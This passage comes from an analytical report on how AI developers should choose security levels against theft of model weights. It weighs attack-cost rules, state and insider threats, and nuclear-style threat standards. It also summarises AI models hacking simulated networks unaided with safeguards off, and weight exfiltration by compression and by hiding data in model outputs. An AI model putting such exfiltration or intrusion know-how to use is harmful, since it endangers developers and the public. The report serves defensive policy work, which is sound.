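| OC1 | $1,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 700 |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 70 |
| OC3 | $1 million | 1 in 5,000 | Never pays |
| OC4 | $10 million | 1 in 500 | Never pays |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 1 in 5 | Never pays |

The rule works as designers intend for the criminal group, because it rules out every operation at the full budget of OC3 or above. To make an OC4 operation unprofitable for the state, the developer would have to keep its chance of success below 1 in 500. No security level is guaranteed to do that, and RAND says only that SL4 can likely stop most OC4 operations. Even if "most" meant 95 percent, an operation would have a 5 percent chance of success, which is 25 times the break-even chance.

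The rule sorts attackers by what they are willing to spend. Once the asset is worth billions, nearly everyone who could attack would find it worthwhile, so the developer needs another way to decide whom to leave out of scope. A hobbyist with $1,000 probably lacks the ability to steal a frontier model, but the rule doesn't account for ability.

The 10 percent chance of success is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.1 percent, the expected gain would be only $5 million, and the rule would exclude both OC4 and OC5 operations at their full budgets. Nobody can measure such a small chance. RAND's experts disagreed most about these attackers, even though they were only giving scores from 1 to 5. A state can also try repeatedly. If it runs ten independent operations at $10 million each, each with a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 percent.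 The state would spend $100 million for an expected gain of more than $900 million.

So far the rule's answers have been correct but useless for scoping. It can also give wrong answers. Some errors arise because the developer has the wrong figure for the asset's value or the attack cost, and better figures would correct them. Others come from the rule's logic and would remain even if the developer knew both figures exactly.

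### Harm to people outside the company

A developer valuing its weights will naturally start with its own losses, which leaves out most of the people a theft could hurt. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If a thief removed those safeguards and someone used the model to start an epidemic, the developer would suffer very little of the harm.

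The size of this gap can decide whether a security measure looks worthwhile. Suppose a developer's defenses leave a 1 percent chance of theft each year, and a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everybody else $50 billion. A program that halves the risk is worth $5 million a year to the developer and $250 million a year to everybody else. If the program costs $100 million a year, a developer that counts only its own losses will turn it down. Nevo adds that competition discourages even companies that would like to do more, since a company that invests heavily in security falls behind if its rivals don't.

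A defender of the rule could answer that harm to others is irrelevant because the rule concerns the thief's gain. If an attack costs more than the thief can gain, nobody attacks and nobody gets hurt. This answer is fair when the thief only wants money. In that case, a developer that used its own losses instead of the thief's gain chose the wrong input.

The rule compares the cost of an attack with the thief's gain, but thieves can miscalculate, and so can the people who estimate the cost. If a pay-television system and a model that could help build a biological weapon were worth the same amount to a thief, the rule would set the same standard for both. Yet a mistake about the television system would lose a company some subscriptions, while a mistake about the model could kill people. Exact figures for the attack cost and the thief's gain would not fix this, because the rule's logic leaves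 out the harm a theft could do to others.

For some attackers, such as terrorist groups, the damage to others is itself the goal, and their spending on an attack is limited only by the money they have.

### What states want and what they have already paid for

According to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property of the F-35 fighter, and China stole many of the plans and designs. China didn't need to sell any aircraft for the theft to be worthwhile. Neither the American development costs nor any market price shows how much China was prepared to spend on the theft.

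States still have budgets and priorities, so the rule could apply to them if the asset's value included military and political advantage. But it is hard to find out how much a government thinks that advantage is worth. Inferring the amount from what the government spends on attacks is circular, because it assumes the weights were worth whatever the state paid to get them. Used this way, the rule fits any attack after it happens, but doesn't help a developer decide beforehand whether to prepare for one.

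Developers can also overestimate what an attack costs a state, because the state has already paid for many of the tools and much of the infrastructure. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion for training. It also cites a Washington Post report that counted 231 cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011.

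A state can spread the fixed cost of an attack over many targets, much as the pirate in the pay-television example spread the cost of breaking a card over thousands of copies. If it spends $50 million on a way into a common type of network equipment and uses it against 100 organizations, the cost is $500,000 per organization. If it has already bought the tool for other purposes, the weights only need to be worth the cost of the one operation to steal them.

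Reusing a tool does cost the attacker something, because every use risks exposing it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites reports that the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day in 2024. If an agency owned one and each use carried a 10 percent chance of discovery, a single use would cost it $500,000 to $700,000 on average. The operation also takes staff away from other work, and a state that gets caught may face sanctions. A developer could in principle include all of this in its estimate of attack cost. The difficulty is getting the inputs, because the developer would need to know what the state already has, and intelligence agencies take great care to hide that.

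Well-funded attackers also choose their methods differently. The National Research Council observes that hackers and common criminals look for the easiest way in, so designers who expect only them can ignore large classes of flaws. A high-grade attacker instead looks for the most obscure flaw, because defenders are least likely to find it and it will give access for longest. The attacker may build a duplicate of the target system and experiment on it without alerting the people who run the original. A designer who ignores slow, expensive techniques may therefore ignore the ones this attacker would prefer.

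### A theft that nobody can undo

A pay-television company that underestimates pirates can send out new cards and choose a chip that is harder to break next time. Each mistake costs fairly little, so the company can find the right level of protection by trial and error. A model developer that underestimates attackers permanently loses control of the weights, and a better estimate helps only with the next model.

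*Computers at Risk* advised organizations that considered a high-grade threat possible but not likely to think seriously about concentrating on recovery from an attack instead of prevention. It warned that nobody can guarantee a system against such a threat, and that the countermeasures are extremely expensive, effective only for a short time and hard to reconcile with other goals.

This advice makes sense for a system that someone might damage or shut down. If an attacker corrupts a bank's records, the bank can restore them from a backup. But a developer whose weights have been copied has lost exclusive possession of them, which no backup can restore. The advice also applies only to threats that an organization considers unlikely, and a developer whose model may be worth billions to a foreign state would find it hard to argue that an attack is unlikely.

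The developer can still partly recover from a theft. It can shut the intruder out before its next model is ready and warn software companies about the kinds of flaws the stolen model is good at finding. RAND considers planning for harm after a theft important but left it out of its 2024 analysis.

The loss also shrinks with time. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A stolen model therefore gives a thief a hacking advantage for perhaps half a year, after which others can download something similar. This is good reason to doubt that every theft would be a lasting disaster. But half a year is enough time to break into many networks, and the thief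 can keep that access after the model becomes obsolete.

The rule compares only attack cost and asset value, so it doesn't account for whether the owner can recover from a theft. Better estimates wouldn't fix this either. If a card and a set of weights had the same attack cost and the same value to a thief, both would pass or both would fail, even though the owner can recover from the theft of the card but not of the weights.

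### Attacks are getting cheaper

Even before AI models could hack, estimates of attack costs varied widely. RAND's illustrative figure for a way into the Chrome browser was $500,000, while Crowdfense was offering up to $3 million in the same year. Pesoli and colleagues explain that the price of an exploit, a working method of attack, differs from the cost of producing one. Buyers pay extra for reliability, secrecy and exclusive use.

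AI has made the early stages of this work very cheap. Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview model a thousand times in search of flaws, for under $20,000 in total, and reported several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that each finding cost at most about $400 to $800, if "several dozen" means 24 to 48. In another experiment, an earlier Anthropic model tried several hundred times to write exploits for the Firefox browser. It succeeded twice, at a cost of about $4,000.

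Anthropic had removed some of the browser's security features for the test, and Firefox's other defenses would have blocked both exploits, so the test does not show that a multimillion-dollar product now costs $2,000. An attacker who wants weights needs an exploit that works undetected on a defended system, and often needs to chain several together. Pesoli and colleagues expect such chains to keep their value while simple reports of possible flaws become cheap.

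Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. It combined the results of about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measured exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one organizations reported 142 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to secure important software, so part of this increase may reflect more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already good at finding flaws, though curl may also have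 had few left.

Later results point to faster progress. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase a year. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than a threefold increase a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

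On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. Its designers gave it stronger security than earlier simulations and didn't deliberately plant a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. RAND's budget for an amateur would pay for twenty runs at that price.

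In the test, no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The simulated company network was also very different from the isolated storage that RAND expects at SL4. The result doesn't show that a hobbyist with the public version could steal weights. But if open models remain four to seven months behind, hobbyists could have a similar model without effective safeguards in the first half of 2027.

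*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that skilled labor has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that AI is now removing this limit. Suppose a developer designs a data center to withstand attacks that cost up to $40 million, and the cost of an equivalent attack halves every six months. Two years later the attack costs $2.5 million, which is within the budget of an ordinary state operation. A developer that uses the rule therefore needs to forecast the attack cost over the whole life of the building.

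### Defenders use AI too

The cost of a successful attack also depends on what defenders do with the same tools. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 bugs for one version of its Firefox browser, and it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. An attacker relying on one of the fixed bugs would have to find another.

AI defenders can also respond during an attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on several simulated networks. The attackers succeeded in 41 to 100 percent of cases when nobody defended the network, and in 0 to 55 percent when AI agents defended it. The best defense on one set of networks cost as little as $1.31 per session. These results qualify those from Zero Energy, where the attacker faced no active defense.

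A frontier developer can also defend itself with its newest models before anyone outside has access to them, an advantage most companies lack.

Finding flaws helps only if somebody repairs them in time. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical study of how flaws attract attackers, treats discovery and repair as separate bottlenecks. In one scenario, defenders repair flaws quickly enough but discover them too slowly, and attackers gain the advantage. Repair can also come too late. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count of 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29 percent of them on or before the day of publication. Nevo expects defenders to adopt AI tools more slowly than attackers because defenders have to test the tools, get approval and install them on critical systems.

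The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A developer that repairs its systems within hours and monitors them with its best models might become more expensive to attack, while one that takes months to make repairs will almost certainly become cheaper to attack. The rule fails here because one of its inputs, the attack cost, is uncertain. A developer can reduce that uncertainty by repeatedly testing its defenses with the latest models.

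### Insiders for hire

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, attackers used login credentials every time they successfully moved from one machine to another. Employees already have credentials, so an organization that can't break in cheaply may prefer to recruit an employee.

Elbaz and colleagues left Class III out of scope because they assumed its attacks would cost more than an attacker could gain from a consumer product. But a funded organization doesn't have to use its most expensive method. Pesoli and colleagues note that attackers who want to take over a software developer's account may find it cheaper and more reliable to buy stolen credentials, recruit an insider or set up a fake company than to develop a zero-day. If stealing the weights by technical means would cost $200 million but a $5 million bribe would also work, the attack cost is $5 million, and an AI developer that priced only the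 technical route would overestimate it.

The rule also fails logically, because dismissing a whole class of attacker when an attack is too expensive assumes that each class has its own methods. IBM's definitions don't support that assumption, since Class III teams may include Class II insiders. A developer that leaves foreign states out of scope still has to consider employees who act with a state's money, equipment and advice.

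In the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, workshop participants consistently named human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, as the most important category of threat. They were discussing the theft of research ideas, which an employee can take more easily than terabytes of weights.

A case at OpenAI shows how little equipment an insider may need. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room on about September 30. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Prosecutors charged an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in that room. A second device allegedly turned up in an unattended bag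 on October 5, according to Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026).

The case is weak evidence about recruitment. The engineer is presumed innocent, and Constantin notes that prosecutors have not alleged a motive or claimed that a foreign government directed the engineer. OpenAI says that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data, and that it used its own models to understand the device and identify who planted it.

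Recruiting insiders is risky because any employee who receives an offer might report it. A developer can increase the risk by requiring two people to approve access to the weights. Suppose a state approaches both, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of agreeing and a 50 percent chance of reporting the offer. The chance that both agree is 4 percent, and the chance that at least one reports it is 75 percent, compared with 20 and 50 percent for a single employee. But if the weights are worth $5 billion to the state, a 4 percent chance of getting them is still worth $200 million, so the developer can't expect the two-person requirement to deter the state on financial grounds. The requirement helps by making a report more likely, which would warn the developer before anyone has copied the weights.

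### Where the rule still works

Comparing cost with gain remains a good guide to what criminals who want money will do. Pesoli and colleagues cite an estimate that by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1 percent of the software flaws published that year. They also cite Verizon's finding that 22 percent of breaches began with stolen or misused credentials and 20 percent with a software flaw. Criminals mostly take the cheapest route that works and move to another target when that route closes. A developer can use the rule to judge whether a gang would spend $1 million to steal its weights, provided it counts what the gang could get from a ransom or a state buyer.

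Raising the attack cost also helps against people who don't make this calculation. A terrorist group that would spend any amount to get a dangerous model still can't mount a $10 million operation with $1 million. Another reason to start with ordinary hackers and criminals, according to the National Research Council, is that a high-grade attacker can use cheap break-ins to gather inside information about a system before the main attack.

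Higher attack costs limit states too, even when the weights are worth far more than the operation, because the leading cyber powers can mount only a few OC5 operations. If a developer can stop OC4 operations, a state that wants the weights has to make them one of its few top priorities and give up another target.

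## What could replace the rule for choosing a level?

When weights are worth billions, the cost-versus-asset rule excludes hardly any attackers, so a developer needs another way to choose a security level. Four candidates are easier to compare using a single invented example. A developer protects a frontier model's 2 terabytes of weights at SL3. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and other people $50 billion. A similar model will be free to download in seven months. Tests show that the developer's model could help a novice make a biological weapon but can't do AI research without people.

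### Spending in proportion to expected loss

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) ask how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information.

Their method needs the chance *t* that somebody attacks, the chance *v* that the attack succeeds if the firm does nothing more, and the loss λ from a breach. They write *L* for *t* times λ, so the expected loss is *vL*. If the firm spends *z* on extra security, the attack's chance of success falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). The firm should choose the *z* that makes this amount as large as possible:

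**[v − S(z, v)] · L − z**

The firm compares the expected loss that security spending prevents with what the spending costs. It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar a firm spends on security reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and that no amount of money reduces that chance to zero. In their model, the firm can't influence whether anyone attacks. It is also risk-neutral, so it regards a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $10 million. New measures have no fixed costs, so the firm can buy security in any amount.

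They then considered two families of formulas for *S*, *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α and β describe how well the spending works. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. In the second family, if the first dollar prevents *y* dollars of expected loss, the best amount to spend is (ln *y*)/*y* of the expected loss. That fraction is zero when *y* is 1, because security only just pays for itself. It peaks at 1/*e* when *y* is about 2.7, then falls because very effective security removes most of the risk cheaply.

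The second family also implies that when information is extremely vulnerable, the best response may be to spend nothing on protecting it. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with *L* at $400,000, extra security is worthwhile only if *v* is between about 10 and 70 percent. They mention that a firm's plan to sell one of its businesses may leak from so many places that guarding it is too expensive. A developer whose staff can all copy the weights might reach the same conclusion, even though the public would want it to reduce that access.

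To apply the method to the example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance each year that somebody tries to steal the weights and a 20 percent chance that the attempt succeeds, which makes the yearly chance of theft 10 percent. Suppose also that the first family applies with β at 1, and that spending $25 million a year would halve that chance. The table repeats the calculation for a 1 percent chance of theft.

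| Whose losses count | Chance of theft before | Expected yearly loss | 37 percent ceiling | Best yearly spending | Chance of theft after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's only | 10% | $100 million | $37 million | $25 million | 5% |
| Everybody's | 10% | $5.1 billion | $1.9 billion | $332 million | 0.7% |
| Developer's only | 1% | $10 million | $3.7 million | Nothing | 1% |
| Everybody's | 1% | $510 million | $188 million | $88 million | 0.2% |

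A later extension of the method adds other people's losses to the firm's own, as the rows for everybody do. In the example, this raises the best spending from $25 million to $332 million. If moving from SL3 to SL4 cost $200 million a year, only the larger budget would cover it. A developer that spent only $25 million would leave other people with an expected loss of $2.5 billion a year. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), which was not focused on AI, calls this kind of gap "rational underinvestment".

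Someone else therefore has to pay the difference or make the developer pay it. Besides public funding, Gekker and colleagues suggest tax incentives and government contracts that depend on a verified security level. They also suggest a minimum standard for all AI companies, so that spending more on security doesn't put any of them at a competitive disadvantage. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies, and they disclose that it could profit from some of their recommendations.

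The method's main weakness is that its inputs are hard to estimate. The developer's best extra spending is $25 million if the chance of theft is 10 percent but nothing if it is 1 percent, and theft is too rare for anyone to measure its chance well enough to know which figure is right.

Gordon and Loeb say that their model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or potentially catastrophic losses. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, so if the inputs are right, $332 million is closer to a minimum than a target. The 37 percent ceiling also doesn't always apply. A guarded building with its own network has a large fixed cost, and building half of one doesn't give half the protection. Other formulas for *S*, which relax one of the original conditions, can justify spending up to 100 percent of the expected loss.

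### A threat that must be resisted at any price

Regulators of nuclear material describe an attacker and require operators to stop it, rather than comparing the cost of an attack with the price of the material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the description of the attacker a design basis threat, and has included it in its regulations since 1979. Operators must defend against this threat "with high assurance".

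Under US rules for nuclear material, the amount of material determines when the strictest requirements apply. According to the legal website FindLaw, Category I begins at 5,000 grams of uranium-235, and each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5 grams of uranium-235, so two kilograms of plutonium are enough, regardless of their price. The rules' objective, according to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, is that work with the material must not endanger the country's defense or create an unreasonable risk to public health and safety.

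An earlier version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule described the attackers in enough detail to design defenses against them. They had automatic weapons, explosives and a four-wheel-drive vehicle, and any employee might be helping them. The NRC revises the description as threats change. Its *Design Basis Threat*, for example, turned requirements similar to those in its April 2003 orders into a general rule.

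The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) provides a method for writing such descriptions. The method starts with an assessment of who might attack and turns it into a statement of their intentions and capabilities. It covers computer security as well as physical security, so it would need less adaptation for model weights than its nuclear origin suggests.

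Nuclear weapons get the most demanding protection of this kind. Anderson and Kuhn (1996) describe a threat that clearly belongs in Class III, in which a rogue state's commandos work with corrupt military staff. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the military to remove some 7,000 American nuclear weapons from other countries or bring them under firm control. Engineers buried code locks deep inside the weapons, and those too simple to hide a lock went into containers that sense tampering.

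If a thief interferes with a weapon, other mechanisms wreck it. Destroying the code is always a priority, because the designers assume that a government would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that works. Tests of one control device showed that chip fragments a millimeter wide survived the explosion meant to destroy the device. Engineers therefore rewrote the software to store each key in two parts, more than a millimeter apart on the chip.

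Competing laboratories and agencies also try to break the designs. Armed forces guard the devices, inspectors arrive without notice, and staff may have to retake their exams at any hour. Anderson and Kuhn credited these measures with stopping rogue governments from stealing nuclear weapons, though not from making them. The record is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many governments seriously tried to steal one.

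For example, a regulator might require any model able to help a novice make a biological weapon to withstand an OC4 operation that has recruited one employee. The developer would then need SL4 even if nobody would pay $1 million for the weights, and it wouldn't have to estimate their value or the chance of an attack. The regulator would have to know what attackers can do, which intelligence agencies understand better than AI companies. Holders of civilian nuclear material must maintain their own protection, whereas taxpayers pay to guard nuclear weapons. Under a system like the civilian one, the developer would pay.

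Naming a threat is still a scoping decision, and experts disagree about which threat to name. For the SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues chose top-priority operations by the most capable states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls security against a superpower implausible and recommends defending against well-funded terrorists and against employees who might leak weights because they believe in unrestricted access to technology. If a dangerous model became public, every terrorist group could get it, and nobody could take it back. Theft by a rival state adds only one more owner, at least until that state's copy leaks. This argument is strong for a model that helps with biological weapons but much weaker for one that speeds up AI research, since a rival state could put that to better use than any terrorist group.

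A government can also try to discourage attacks that a developer can't stop. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring states from theft and sabotage as the top priority in AI security.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works least well after a theft, because a copied file can't carry a mechanism that ruins it, as a bomb can. The nearest equivalent would be in the chips that run the model. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits into each AI chip. Each circuit would block part of the chip's work unless it regularly received fresh authorization, and ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5 percent of a large chip. But the proposal applies only to future chips, and a thief could run stolen weights on older ones.

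### A level that rises with the model's abilities

A regulator or developer also has to decide which models need the strongest protection, and could base that decision on what each model can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that protections will become stricter as AI systems become more capable and the risks grow. The SL5 standard similarly uses capability thresholds, set by each developer, to determine which models it covers.

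A model's abilities determine how much harm a thief could do with it and influence who will try to steal it. If a model can only write advertisements, its theft mainly hurts the owner, and SL2 may be enough. If it can help a novice make a biological weapon, terrorists have a reason to want it and the public bears most of the harm. If it can do AI research by itself, the most capable states will want it. Thiergart and colleagues call a company close to that point a primary use case for SL5. They expect more of the value of such a company's best models to come from research inside the company, and less from serving customers.

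The model in the example falls between these extremes, so it might need SL3 or SL4, depending on where the developer sets the threshold. Because the developer would probably pay for the security, it would have an incentive to set the threshold where it had already planned to stop spending.

This method replaces uncertain sums of money with abilities a developer can test. But somebody still has to work out how each ability leads to harm. Gekker and colleagues suggest building a database of past cyber operations that records the attackers' capabilities, the defenses they faced and what happened. They warn that the same ability can have different effects depending on whether a state, a criminal group or a terrorist uses it. Until researchers have done more of this work, developers will have to set thresholds mostly by judgment.

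The tests can also miss an ability that a thief might bring out by training the model further or giving it better tools. The method can be too strict when people can already download another model with the same dangerous ability, because guarding this one then prevents little additional harm.

Timing is a bigger difficulty, because strong defenses take years to build and a developer can't test a model before training it. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. They think SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is more optimistic.

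On either estimate, if the model in the example turned out to need SL4, it would probably be obsolete before the developer finished the upgrade. The developer therefore has to choose a level for models it hasn't built yet. As a partial remedy, Nevo suggests that the US government support small, highly secure data centers that could run models but not train large ones. If tests showed that a finished model was more dangerous than expected, its developer could move it there in an emergency.

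### Making theft take too long

Because weights lose value as similar models appear, a defense may only need to slow the thief down. The time it takes to copy a file out of a data center is the file's size divided by the rate at which data can leave. At 1 megabyte a second, the 2-terabyte file in the example takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. To make the copying last the seven months until a free alternative appears, the developer would have to limit outgoing data to about 110 kilobytes a second.

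But a thief can compress the file before sending it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small language model 16-fold with little loss of performance. Companies avoid such extreme compression because restoring the model takes a lot of computing, but a thief would need to restore it only once. A 16-fold reduction would cut the 23 days to about a day and a half. To make the transfer last seven months, the developer would have to limit outgoing data to about 7 kilobytes a second. Brown and colleagues think larger models may compress even better, though their main performance tests used models with only 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

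Slower copying also gives the developer more time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a thief who needs *T* days has a (1 − *p*)^*T* chance of finishing undetected. If *p* is 5 percent, that chance is about 31 percent for a 23-day transfer and 93 percent for one that takes a day and a half.

A limit of 7 kilobytes a second, or about 0.6 gigabytes a day, might suit a model that a few researchers use inside the company, but not one that serves the public. Hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of a provider's data centers every day, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

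Rinberg and colleagues therefore look for weights hidden in the model's answers by checking each answer against what the model would normally have produced. This leaves a thief little room to hide anything. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check slowed a hidden transfer by a factor of more than 200. If the same factor applied to the example at 1 megabyte a second, stealing a file compressed 16-fold would take about 290 days, which is longer than seven months. If the file were compressed 100-fold, the upper end of the range that Brown and colleagues consider achievable, it would take only about 46 days.

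This defense mainly requires the developer to accept slower connections and run computers that check the answers, which should cost far less than a new building. The developer needs to know how small a thief could make the file, how much data can leave by every route, and how long the weights will matter. A mistake about any of these can ruin the calculation. For example, a network limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk. Thiergart and colleagues add that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output the company needs, so it becomes less useful if models shrink or their users need more text.

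Weights can also stay dangerous after they stop being commercially valuable. In the example, a free model will match the stolen model's general performance after seven months. If the free model's developer removed dangerous biology from its training data, a terrorist would still prefer the stolen model. The stolen model's developer would then need to delay the theft until free models had the same dangerous ability, which might take years.

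If delay fails, the developer may still be able to prove the theft. A hidden mark in the weights would help identify a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues consider it the most promising of the defenses they studied because it is cheap and fairly hard to remove.

### What high security costs

Whichever method a developer uses, the highest levels are expensive. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centers to need tens of billions of dollars. The US government would own them, and partnerships with private companies would run them. Gekker and colleagues note that similar partnerships often have contracts of more than twenty years. That is a long commitment for an industry whose products can be out of date within months.

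Security also slows research. Under the SL5 standard, researchers would have to wait for tests and a digital signature before running new code on protected weights. Staff couldn't use wireless devices or make video calls in the secure areas. Training one model across several sites might become impossible. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel rules can drive away talented people and leave a company dependent on a few employees with the right clearance.

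Outsiders would lose access too, because the standard's network has no outside connection. Customers couldn't use a protected model online, and independent researchers who test models for safety problems would have to visit a secure site or rely on the developer's own results. A company that makes its money by selling access to its best model would have to sell a weaker one or protect the best one at a lower level.

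To reduce these costs, Nevo proposes developing the tools for SL5 now without necessarily using all of them. Simply having the tools ready doesn't slow research, but somebody has to pay for them years before anyone knows whether they are necessary. A developer would also have to accept the restrictions just when its model had become most valuable, and might be reluctant to if a close competitor hadn't.

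## What have developers promised, and what level have they reached?

The leading AI developers already tie security to what a model can do. Each publishes a policy that lists dangerous abilities and the protections it plans for a model that has them. They write these policies themselves and can change them. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, and at least two of the revisions changed or clarified which attackers the company tries to stop.

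### What Anthropic promises

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Its first threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. ASL is Anthropic's own scale, and ASL-3 doesn't cover the same attackers as RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

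Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Under the policy then in force, ASL-3 was meant to protect against criminal groups, hacktivists, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programs that attack widely with known techniques. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups that have state-level resources and could develop new zero-day attacks. The stated reason was that further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

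Eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that the security standard does not cover. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. This definition depends more on a person's job than on their skill, and it may cover many people.

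Anthropic explains the change by saying that the danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards for anyone who uses it, was a more likely cause than theft. It also said the few employees able to steal the model did not significantly affect the risk. That view is reasonable if an employee sells the file to one buyer, but less reasonable if the employee posts it online, since a single leak would give everyone the model without safeguards.

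The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the security appendix of Anthropic's report on its own risks. The appendix puts cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage in scope for ASL-3, and leaves out sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models did not warrant protection against the excluded attackers, but in the appendix it concedes that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop them.

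The appendix also lists ten security measures, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights, and a new login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Six of the ten come with caveats that Anthropic removed from the public version, and readers can't tell which six.

### Two standards for the most dangerous models

The policy sets higher thresholds for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at both thresholds, but its own commitments are more modest. For the weapons threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. For the automated research threshold, it promises ambitious research projects on security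 against the world's best-resourced attackers, but no particular security level.

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard alone, because if it paused to build stronger defenses and its competitors did not, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Its policy does include some conditional promises. For example, Anthropic would delay development if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead with a model able to automate research, until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also match competitors if all of them had already made that case. Neither promise applies in a close race when some rivals have weak security, which is roughly the situation that worries Anthropic most.

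The industry-wide standard also has an unusual rule that developers and states accepting a credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If China and the United States both joined such a regime, an American developer could in principle exclude Chinese intelligence from the threats it must defend against. The required security level would then depend partly on diplomacy, and a developer would need great confidence in the agreement before relaxing any defenses.

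In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its published safety roadmap that the research projects had produced a prototype of the company's main workflows and infrastructure under "extreme security practices". A prototype shows the company how such restrictions would affect its daily work, but it doesn't protect a model in use.

Anthropic's policy does not list hacking among its four threats, so no improvement in a model's hacking skill automatically requires better security for its weights. Yet according to the blog post, hacking accounted for more of the changes in the August report than anything else. The post also states that Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organizations can use, have the same weights but different filters on requests. Someone who stole the weights would not be restricted by those filters.

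### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

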